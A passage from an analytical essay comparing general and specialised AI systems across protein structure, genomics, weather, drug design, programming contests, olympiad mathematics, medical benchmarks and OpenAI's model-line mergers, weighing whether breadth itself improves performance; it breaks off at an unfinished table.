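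To widen the range of molecules the system could handle, the developers took out some of the knowledge they had built into AlphaFold 2. Its structure module worked with pieces shaped like amino acids, which doesn't help with a drug molecule. AlphaFold 3 uses *diffusion* instead. In training, the developers add random noise to the positions of the atoms, and the network learns to recover the true ones. To make a prediction, it starts with noise and removes it in steps. This works for any collection of atoms. The new network also has no built-in rule that a molecule stays the same when rotated, much as AlphaZero did without the symmetry of the Go board. AlphaFold 2's built-in geometry helped it learn from limited data, which makes it a good counterexample to a crude version of Sutton's lesson. AlphaFold 3 suggests that such knowledge becomes a hindrance when developers want a system to handle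 more kinds of molecules.

While the wider model was being trained, some abilities peaked early and began to decline while others still needed more training, so the developers had to keep adjusting the mixture of examples. In one benchmark, 4.4% of predictions contained a part with the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. The model also sometimes predicted a plausible but false structure for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. On a small set of RNA molecules, it was less accurate than the best contest entry, which had help from human experts. Like AlphaFold 2, it predicts static structures for molecules that move.

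Genomics followed a similar course. Most variation in human DNA lies outside the parts that code for proteins, and changes there can affect when and how strongly a cell uses a gene. Before AlphaGenome, researchers could choose between models specialised in one kind of effect and broader models that were often worse at predicting it. AlphaGenome takes a million letters of DNA as input and predicts 5,930 kinds of laboratory measurement for human cells. To assess a mutation, it compares its predictions for the original and altered sequences. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) found in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* that it equalled or beat the best competing model in 25 of 26 tests of predicting a mutation's effects.

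AlphaGenome is the best available model, but its accuracy is limited. For 17,675 mutations known to affect gene activity, the correlation between its predictions and the measured effects was 0.50, but it dropped to 0.10 when the researchers compared only the size of the effects, ignoring direction. So the model is fairly good at predicting whether a mutation turns a gene up or down, but poor at predicting by how much.

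People use AlphaGenome much as they use AlphaFold. In September 2026, Google DeepMind released an atlas of its predictions for 9 billion possible single-letter changes to human DNA, free for non-commercial use. Qubit's *Az emberi genom AI-atlaszával rukkolt elő a Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that the atlas doesn't replace laboratory experiments. In *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis*, a study of an inflammatory disease of the spine, researchers used statistics to choose five suspicious mutations, then used AlphaGenome to make predictions about them.

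AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome each replaced several narrower models with one. This supports Ngo's point about shared abilities, at least for tasks that draw on the same chemistry or the same DNA, but it is not evidence that a chatbot's training on books and websites would help with those tasks.

### Weather forecasts and medicines

Weather forecasting meets the same conditions as protein structure prediction. There are decades of public records, the output is a fixed set of quantities on a grid, and forecasts can be checked against the actual weather every day. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. GenCast followed in 2024 with forecasts that give probabilities. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model alongside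 its physics-based one since February 2025. These systems still start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere made by conventional methods.

Drug design is a harder case. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet spun out of DeepMind in 2021, has built IsoDDE, which predicts structures as AlphaFold 3 does but also estimates how strongly a drug will bind to a protein and finds places where it might attach. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the molecules least like those in the training data. The company also reported that IsoDDE produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets, and that its estimates of binding strength could beat physics-based simulations that need an experimental structure.

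Mohammed AlQuraishi, who works on open versions of AlphaFold at Columbia University, called Isomorphic's IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. He also complained that the company had revealed nothing about how the system works, so it's hard to know what the improvement came from. Isomorphic has sought access to drug companies' private data, but Gabriele Corso, who helped develop the open competitor Boltz-2, doubts that such data was essential.

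Investors are willing to pay for specialised systems. Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November 2026, bringing its total to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). But the company had not yet given a medicine to anyone. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* argues that AI is getting better at designing drugs that fit their targets in the body, but that most drugs that fail in trials already fit well. They fail because the target was the wrong one, and for many diseases nobody knows the right one.

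A system like IsoDDE can therefore lead its field and still remove only part of the delay. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, expects AI to cut average development time from 12 years to about eight within a decade, and hopes it will raise the approval rate for drugs in human trials from 8% to 12%. Those gains would be very valuable, but far smaller than what AlphaFold achieved for protein structures.

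Alphabet's companies and others are still building narrow scientific models in 2026. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open atlas of proteins made with a model called ESMFold2. AlphaFold 3, AlphaGenome and IsoDDE did better than the other scientific software they were compared with, but none of those comparisons included a general language model.

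### General models that call narrow ones

A general model can leave protein structure prediction to AlphaFold, just as it can pass a chess position to Stockfish. Scientific databases are starting to support this. InterPro, which sorts proteins into families, added a connection in September 2026 that lets AI models query it directly, as EMBL-EBI's *InterPro 110.0 and InterProScan 6* explains. Announcing its new funding, Isomorphic Labs (2026) described a similar arrangement within one company, where a suite of simulation models is combined with the company's own agents, which reason about biological systems.

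Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, works at an earlier stage of research. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language, and several agents built on Gemini propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and revise the best. The agents can search the literature and use specialised models such as AlphaFold. In one test, researchers asked the system for existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia. In their laboratory experiments, some of the drugs it suggested inhibited cancer cells.

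AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced three months later, searches for algorithms. It needs a starting program and an automatic way to score the results:

1. Gemini models propose changes to the program.
2. The system runs each new version and scores it.
3. The best versions go into a collection from which the models draw their next ideas.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. DeepMind had previously adapted AlphaZero into AlphaTensor, a system specialised for this problem, but for grids of this size AlphaTensor had beaten the old method only in arithmetic with zeros and ones. AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of work in Google's data centres, which freed about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

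Whether these arrangements count as consolidation depends on what the general model replaces. An agent that calls AlphaFold does the work of the scientist who would have chosen the protein, run the program and interpreted the result. The whole system becomes more agentic, but AlphaFold still does the same narrow task, so this is division of labour. In AlphaEvolve, general models took over the work of a specialised one, which is consolidation, although someone still has to write a scoring program for every new problem. The co-scientist is a mixture, because its agents have specialised roles but share an underlying model.

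Developers have little economic reason to build AlphaFold's abilities into a general model. The specialised network is cheap to train, and it can predict the structure of a typical protein in about a minute on one chip. A general model would have to match its accuracy at a similar cost. The best reason to try would be if learning about protein shapes improved the model's reasoning about something else, such as a drug's side effects, but giving the model a written description of AlphaFold's output may be enough for that.

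DeepMind now puts more of its effort into general-purpose systems. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that the lab broke up the AlphaFold team and moved most of the original authors to other work, including projects based on Gemini. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its scientific research, said that the lab had concentrated on "grand challenges" for nine years but that its strategy had evolved. It is also building Gemini-powered systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. Some of the team went to specialised projects on enzymes, nuclear fusion and genomics, and Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, points out that AlphaFold had largely accomplished its task, so the breakup was not a judgement that narrow models had failed.

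### Did the grand challenges need general AI?

AlphaFold fits a pattern that Ngo described in a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky. The program that mastered chess, which people once considered the pinnacle of human reasoning, was useless for almost anything else. The systems that later succeeded at Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding were also far less general than people had expected. Ngo predicted that this pattern would continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

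The cases on Ngo's list are a biased sample. They are good evidence about problems that resemble protein folding, but weak evidence about the rest of science. Researchers choose grand challenges partly because they are well specified, since a contest needs rules and a way to tell who has won. Chess and Go have both, and CASP provided them for protein folding. "Find out which protein to target in Alzheimer's disease" has neither, so it never became a contest. Leaving out problems like this makes narrow systems look more capable than they are.

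Yudkowsky also objected to treating all hard problems alike. He was quite willing to believe that an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, before AI became capable enough to cause a catastrophe. He was much less willing to believe that an AI could, before then, design microscopic machinery for proteins to build, which he considered a different order of problem.

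In November 2026, according to Hindustan Times, a mathematician at Anthropic reported finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a general model that also writes software and answers questions about tax. If the proof is correct, it fits Ngo's forecast if the forecast means that great problems will be solved before AI can do everything a person can, but not if it means that specialised systems will solve them. It would also show that a well-specified goal isn't enough to favour a narrow system. A computer can check a proof even more reliably than assessors can check a protein structure, but AlphaFold could learn from about 100,000 solved examples of the same problem, and there is no such collection of proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.

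## Direct comparisons of general and specialised systems

Researchers have tested general and specialised systems against each other in programming, mathematics, science and medicine, although the tests of AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome did not include general language models. The general system has usually done better, but it was usually also newer and larger, so these results don't establish that its breadth helped.

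### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would keep four things the same for both systems:

- the base model they started from
- the data about the subject that they could learn from
- the computation they used, in training and in answering
- the test, including how people or software graded it

The base model probably matters most in these comparisons, because general models improve so quickly. Suppose a general model scores 60 on a medical exam, and a version fine-tuned on medical texts scores 70. A year later, a new general model scores 80. It beats the older specialised model by 10 points, even though specialising added 10 points the only time anyone tried it. A fine-tuned version of the new model might score more than 80.

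Let *G*<sub>old</sub> and *G*<sub>new</sub> be the scores of the two general models, and *S*<sub>old</sub> the score of the specialised version of the old one. Then

*G*<sub>new</sub> − *S*<sub>old</sub> = (*G*<sub>new</sub> − *G*<sub>old</sub>) − (*S*<sub>old</sub> − *G*<sub>old</sub>).

When a new general model is compared with a specialised version of an older model, the general model's lead equals the gain from moving to the newer model minus the gain from specialising the old one. The general model can therefore score higher even if specialising always helps. Most studies do not include *S*<sub>new</sub>, the score of a specialised version of the new model.

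Differences in training data can also make specialisation look more useful than it is. A specialised model that outperforms a general one because it learned from private hospital records has a real advantage, but the general model's developer could remove that advantage by buying the same records.

None of the comparisons below clearly meets all four conditions, though a few come close.

### Programming contests

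OpenAI entered a specialised system in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, and later tried a more general one on the same problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes both attempts. The specialised system, o1-ioi, started from o1, OpenAI's first large reasoning model. Engineers gave it further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, then built a strategy around it for choosing which programs to submit:

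1. Split each problem into its subtasks, which the contest scores separately, and generate 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model write 256 test inputs per subtask, along with checks that the inputs are valid.
3. Run every program on these inputs, and group together the programs that give identical outputs.
4. Rank the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. Engineers tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.
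5. Submit the best programs for each subtask in rotation, starting with the hardest, and stop working on a subtask once it is solved.

Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 points, placing it at the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the selection strategy left too many of them out of the 50 allowed per problem.

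The later general model, o3, scored 396 with only 50 submissions per problem. Nobody split the problems into subtasks for it or grouped its programs. OpenAI still used a human-designed rule to choose submissions, but a much simpler one. It generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. The contest took place after o3's training data ended, so o3 is unlikely to have seen the problems.

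o3 also learned during training to check its own work. For some problems it writes a slow program that tries every possibility, runs it on small cases, and compares the answers with those of its fast program. Engineers had built a comparable testing procedure for o1-ioi by hand. This supports Ngo's view that systems which learn their own organisation will outperform ones that people design. It is also a small gain in agency, because o3 decides when to run such a check.

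OpenAI also measured each stage on CodeForces, a contest website that rates its users on a scale similar to Elo.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1 with extra programming training | 1807 | 93rd |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with its complete strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th |

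Specialising o1 to make o1-ioi raised its rating by 541 points on the same test. Extra training accounted for 134 of those points, and the other 407 came from filtering and ranking candidate programs, which takes additional computation. Moving from o1 to o3 raised the rating by 1,051 points, about twice as much as specialising did, so o3 rated 510 points above o1-ioi.

That lead doesn't isolate the effect of generality, because OpenAI trained o3 with much more computation than o1. The comparison also didn't include a specialised version of o3, so it doesn't show what the olympiad strategy would have added.

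o3's results on a different kind of programming are better evidence of its generality. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in existing software, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 with no special strategy for choosing answers. A procedure for splitting olympiad problems into subtasks does not help with these problems.

Hand-built strategies can still make up for a weaker model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a strategy that groups and ranks large numbers of candidate programs. With it, gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics.

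### Olympiad mathematics

Google DeepMind made a similar switch in mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, its specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal standard. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems then took two to three days.

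A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google's general model, solved five of six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the system read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's 4.5-hour limit.

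Almost everything differed between the two tests, including the problems, so a lead of one problem is weak evidence about which system was better at mathematics. The clearer improvements are that Deep Think needed no translators and finished in hours instead of days.

DeepMind gave this version of Deep Think extra reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, a curated collection of good solutions, and some hints about how to approach olympiad problems, so it is closer to *S*<sub>new</sub> than to *G*<sub>new</sub>. The result is evidence that a general model with some mathematical training can replace a system built for mathematics, but it doesn't show that the training was unnecessary.

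DeepMind is still working on its formal systems. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, whereas olympiad officials had to read and grade Deep Think's proofs. Luong and Lockhart expect the most useful agents to combine fluency in ordinary language with formally verified reasoning.

### Scientific models

Shanghai AI Laboratory trained Intern-S1-Pro, a trillion-parameter model, on both general and scientific material. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares it with Biology-Instruction, a specialised model for tasks such as predicting a protein's stability from its sequence. Both were trained on the same biological data, though Intern-S1-Pro's developers rewrote their copy in more fluent language. Intern-S1-Pro did better on 17 of 21 tasks and averaged 52.5, against 39.2 for Biology-Instruction.

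Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 at predicting how brightly a protein fluoresces, while the specialised model scored 2.57. That result is an outlier. Together with one other protein task, it accounts for almost half of the total gain, and the median gain across the 21 tasks was about 7 points. The specialised model was clearly better on some tasks, including sorting RNA molecules into families, where it scored 63.1 and Intern-S1-Pro scored 34.5.

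Few other studies come so close to using the same data, but the models differed greatly in size. The paper attributes the improvement to size and general reasoning ability together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Scores for other general models on the same biology tests make the result easier to interpret.

| Model | Average on the biology tests |
|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | 52.5 |
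| Biology-Instruction | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.2 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were much better than Intern-S1-Pro at programming, but on these tests they scored less than a third as high as the specialised model. General ability was evidently a poor substitute for training on biological sequences. Intern-S1-Pro, which had both, scored 13 points higher than the specialised model and at least 40 points higher than the other general models.

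Training a model on different kinds of data together doesn't automatically improve it. The developers found that mixing scientific and general data could confuse the model, so they put a different instruction in front of each kind during training. They also turned tables of chemical data into sentences.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental evidence such as spectra and microscope images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, reached 54.9%, and the best specialised one reached 29.0%.

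All four specialised models, including Intern-S1-Pro, belong to Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern family. Intern-S1-Pro's developers call it a "Specializable Generalist" and present its win over Biology-Instruction as a success for generality, while Han and colleagues count its low score as a failure of specialisation. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they can't both be evidence that broad models generally win.

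Han and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate specialisation from size or training. The general group also included many of the newest models from the richest companies. Comparing each Intern model with the general model its developers started from would be more informative.

### Medical training on the same base

Medicine offers a cleaner comparison, because Google has published both Gemma 3, a small general model, and MedGemma, a version of it with extra medical training. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two at the same size and also tests larger general models. The table gives scores for the 4-billion-parameter versions and for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

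| Test | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (exam questions) | 52.4 | 64.1 | 93.9 |
| MedXpertQA (text questions) | 11.6 | 14.2 | 43.1 |
| Skin conditions | 52.5 | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| Tissue samples | 37.1 | 69.8 | 42.7 |
| Retina photographs | 14.4 | 64.9 | 27.7 |

MedGemma's medical training helped on every test in the table, and on 12 of the 13 question-answering tests in the study. The exception was college biology, where the score fell from 77.8 to 70.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model, was still far better at answering written questions. But its size didn't make up for missing training on tissue samples and retina photographs. MedGemma beat it by 27 points on tissue samples and 37 points on retina photographs.

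Some of MedGemma's advantage comes from having been trained on other examples from the same skin, tissue and retina collections used to test it. But it also outscored Gemma 3 by 15.5 and 18.1 points on two collections of chest X-rays from sources not used in its training.

Medical fine-tuning doesn't always make a model better at medical tasks. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with UltraMedical, a medically fine-tuned model of the same family and size. The general model chose the correct definition of a medical term from five options 76.1% of the time and the medical model 74.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. On judging whether a term in a patient's record was jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand, the general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%, where guessing would score 50%.

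The fine-tuned model had become too likely to label terms as jargon. Of the 368 terms that it got wrong and the general model got right, 367 were ordinary terms it had labelled as jargon. Keng and Sun then closed the gap with the general model by adjusting how heavily the fine-tuned model weighted its internal components, without otherwise retraining it. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have biased the model's classifications without erasing its knowledge.

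The comparison covers only two narrow tasks and one pair of models, so it can't support a conclusion about medical fine-tuning in general. It does show that a model labelled "medical" won't necessarily handle medical language better than its general counterpart.

Comparisons of many models often find that medical models do worse than general ones. In *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text, most medical models trailed general models, partly because developers had built them on outdated base models and trained them mainly on published research, which reads very differently from a doctor's notes. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* likewise found that most medical models were no better than several general ones, but warns against concluding that medical fine-tuning doesn't work, because the models differed in age and size.

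How well a specialised model compares with general ones also depends on the task. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%. It was strong at classifying specific disorders but trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at writing a management plan, scoring 81.7% to Claude's 96.2%. Fine-tuning can supply the knowledge needed to recognise a disorder, but planning a patient's care requires combining many facts about one person.

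A very small model can be enough for a fixed administrative task. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* reports that a model with 0.1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on one hospital's data, sorted patients' requests better than a general model with 7 billion. The test favoured the smaller model, because the larger one hadn't trained on that hospital's categories. It was still realistic, since a hospital can often choose between training a small model on its own records and using a general one without further training.

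### Clinical products

Doctors mostly use finished products, which add search, citations and instructions to a language model. The two largest recent comparisons of these products with general models reached opposite conclusions.

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. The scores given here are from the version published in *Nature Medicine*, as reported in eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On licensing-exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On realistic health conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, GPT scored 88.0%, and the clinical products scored 62.6% and 61.3%. The general models also did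 better on questions doctors had asked at work.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), Feng, Patel and colleagues had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The 620 questions were real queries that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, and each evaluator judged questions from their own speciality. The study scored each system by subtracting the percentage of comparisons it lost from the percentage it won.

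| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

Ties were common, so OpenEvidence's lead is smaller than it may look. Doctors rated it more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and about equal in the rest.

The source of the questions could explain part of the disagreement. According to Feng and colleagues, the earlier study took its real questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system, while their own came from OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of system that doctors had originally asked performed better. People probably ask each system what they expect it to answer well, and OpenEvidence's developers have tuned it for its own users.

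Grading matters too, because the two studies also disagreed about HealthBench. Doctors in the later study preferred OpenEvidence on a sample of HealthBench questions, though by a smaller margin (14.1 points for accuracy). In the earlier study, 12 clinicians from one institution scored answers to the real queries one at a time on a standard scale. Feng and colleagues instead asked specialists which of two answers was better. An answer may score well on a rubric by covering a list of expected points, while a doctor comparing two answers can prefer the one that would be more useful with a patient.

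Each study has weaknesses. A reviewer of the first version of the *Nature Medicine* paper wrote in the published *Peer Review File* that its design had fundamental flaws. In the later study, OpenEvidence itself collected the data and ran the survey, although the researchers were independent of the company and agreed the plan. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the evaluation. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts, and the preference for OpenEvidence was weaker among the rest. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, which may also have lowered its ratings, since doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

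Feng and colleagues' study is better designed to measure which answers doctors prefer, and OpenEvidence kept its lead among doctors without accounts. But the general models received little clinical instruction, so a hospital might get much of the same benefit by giving one of them better instructions and sources. The medical correspondent Simon Spichak notes that OpenEvidence is also built on a language model. The comparison therefore supports customising a product but does not show whether the underlying model needs to be specialised. Spichak adds that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of system improves patients' health.

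### The same model with more to choose from

A general agent has to work out what kind of task it faces before it can start. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, measured how this affects performance using General AgentBench, which combines existing tests of searching, programming, reasoning and using other software. They ran each of ten models through the tests twice, once with only the tools for the kind of task being tested and once with the tools for every kind.

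Every model's average score fell when it had all the tools. Seven of the ten lost between 10% and about 31% of their original score. GPT-5's average fell from 60.9 to 47.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 7%. The worst result on a single test was Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from 61.3 to 24.0 on long reasoning problems.

Some search scores went up. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, rose from 16.2 to 23.1. Some of the extra tools queried particular databases, which sometimes worked better than an ordinary web search. One agent looking for information about an AI model queried a catalogue of models and found details that the search engine had missed.

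Because the same model took both versions of each test, differences in age or size cannot explain the losses. But the experiment includes no specialised models. The agents worked better when someone had chosen suitable tools for them, which supports building narrow products on general models. A developer could get the same benefit in a general product by adding a step that selects the tools. All ten models date from 2025, and their losses ranged from 7% to 31%, which suggests that the problem depends on how developers train them.

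Narrower instructions can help as well. In the simulated market of *Economy of Minds*, all agents used the same frozen model and differed only in their instructions and tools. Successful agents produced modified copies of themselves, while those that ran out of money disappeared. The generalist multiplied briefly after about 11 tasks, then fell back to a single copy, while two families of specialists grew to five to eight agents each. The specialists' instructions became more precise over time, while the generalist's accumulated vague advice about many jobs.

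On the financial research test, the market averaged 52.5% across runs, while a single agent with every tool scored 45.0%. The market had the advantage of more computation, because its agents used 30 training tasks to improve their instructions. Without the step that replaced failed agents with new ones, its average fell to 26.0%, so dividing up the work was not enough on its own. In mathematics, the market's best run scored 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a complete agent, but its average across runs was only 43.9%. I take this as evidence that well-designed specialisation can help, but not that it usually does.

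### Separating generality from newer models

The table grades each comparison against the four conditions. "Same computation" refers to answering the questions, since additional training always takes some extra computation.

| Comparison | Same base | Same data | Same computation | Same test | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and o1-ioi | Yes | No | No | Yes | Specialised |
| o1-ioi and o3 | No | No | No | Yes | General |
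| AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2, and Deep Think | No | No | No | No | General, with extra mathematics |
| Biology-Instruction and Intern-S1-Pro | No | Nearly | No | Yes | General, with the same biology |
| Science-specialised and general models on SEE | No | No | No | Yes | General |
| Gemma 3 and MedGemma (4 billion parameters) | Yes | No | Roughly | Yes | Specialised on most tests |
| Llama-3.1-8B and UltraMedical | Yes | No | Roughly | Yes | General |
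| Clinical products and general models | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes, within each study | Disputed |
| General AgentBench, few tools and all tools | Yes | Yes | Not fixed | Yes | Fewer tools |
| *Economy of Minds*, finance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Specialised agents |

The general models that most clearly beat specialised systems all had a different base model from those systems, usually a newer or larger one. Where developers added specialised training to the same base model, it helped in two cases out of three. Once age and size are accounted for, these studies contain very little evidence that breadth in itself makes a model better at a specialised task.

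Intern-S1-Pro comes closest to providing such evidence, but its size could explain its results equally well. A proper test would be to train two models of the same size on the same biology data, with the same total computation. The rest of the training would use general text and images for one model and more biology data for the other. If the broader model did better at biology, neither its size nor the amount of biology data could explain the result.

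The evidence is stronger for broad training as a starting point. Both o1-ioi and MedGemma began as general models, and their developers added specialised skills with a small fraction of the effort needed to build a capable model from scratch. This is what we would expect from Barnett's cost argument.

The correction matters less to customers, who can buy the newer model whatever the reason for its success. A recent general model is a sensible default for work that is mostly reading, reasoning and writing. Specialised systems keep a large advantage where general training includes little of the relevant data, as with retina photographs and biological sequences. Chess engines outperform language models for a similar reason.

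A company that specialises a model may have to repeat the work for each new base model. In the earlier cost example, the specialised model paid for itself after 100 billion tokens. If a better general model makes it obsolete after four months, the company has to process tokens at a rate of 300 billion a year to break even. Keeping the training examples and tests would make the next version cheaper to build.

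## What labs have released: model lines merged and split

A lab with a separate line of models for programming has to retrain that line each time its general model improves. It presumably keeps releasing new versions only as long as it thinks the extra work is worthwhile. Release histories are therefore good evidence of which lines labs thought worth maintaining, but much weaker evidence of why. A lab may drop a line because the general model has caught up, because customers found the choice confusing, or because it needed the chips for something else.

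### A promise to unify

At the start of 2025, OpenAI had two main series of language models. The GPT series, which included GPT-4o, answered straight away. The o-series, which began with o1, reasoned at length before answering, so it was slower but better at mathematics, science and programming. ChatGPT users chose between them in a menu called the "model picker".

In February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to simplify the company's model lineup. "We hate the model picker as much as you do," he wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025). He said GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model that didn't reason before answering. OpenAI would then combine its GPT and o-series models in systems that could use all its tools and reason at length when needed. GPT-5 would incorporate o3, which OpenAI would no longer release on its own.

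OpenAI released o3 on its own after all, two months later. GPT-5 followed in August and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), replaced GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as the default in ChatGPT.

The single name still covered separate fast and reasoning models. A router chose between them according to the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed, and phrases such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on how often its choices led to correct answers, which answers people preferred, and when they switched models by hand. Altman had promised unified "systems", so offering one menu option backed by separate models arguably kept the promise.

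### What became of the router

OpenAI removed the router for most users after four months. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes a note dated 11 December 2025 in which the company ended "automatic model switching for reasoning" on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. Those users then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they asked for a reasoning model. The change affected hundreds of millions of people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The more expensive plans kept the router.

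*OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users*, a 2025 summary, reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from less than 1% to 7% but reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because they preferred quick answers to better ones. Gizmodo saw the rollback as a way to save money. Both explanations are plausible, since reasoning makes an answer slower and more expensive. Neither has much to do with whether one network can handle quick and difficult questions equally well.

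OpenAI's fast and reasoning models moved further apart for a while. The company released GPT-5.2 in Instant, Thinking and Pro versions. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025) describes these as being for everyday work, complex tasks and the hardest questions, respectively. OpenAI then released its next fast model, GPT-5.3 Instant, and two days later its next reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default in May 2026.

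In August 2026, eighteen months after Altman's promise, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both instant and reasoned answers (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Previously, the tone and style could change when a user asked for more thought, and OpenAI wanted the response to feel like it came from the same model taking extra time. People were again choosing by hand how long the model should think. Subscribers used a slider, while free users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a "Think" button.

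### GPT-5.4 and the coding line

While OpenAI was merging its chat and reasoning models, it was also developing separate models for Codex, its programming tool. One of them, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, solved 76% of a set of computer-security challenges in November 2025. GPT-5 had solved 27% in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The improvement combines three months of general progress with whatever the specialised training added.

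In March 2026 OpenAI merged its Codex line into its main line with GPT-5.4. It described GPT-5.4 as its first mainline reasoning model with the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, and its first general-purpose model with built-in computer use. OpenAI argued that these skills matter most in combination, on long tasks where a model uses tools and corrects its own work with less help from people. It also said the name was partly meant to simplify the choice of model in Codex.

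It is also the best-documented merger by any lab, because OpenAI published scores for the merged model and for both of its predecessors.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
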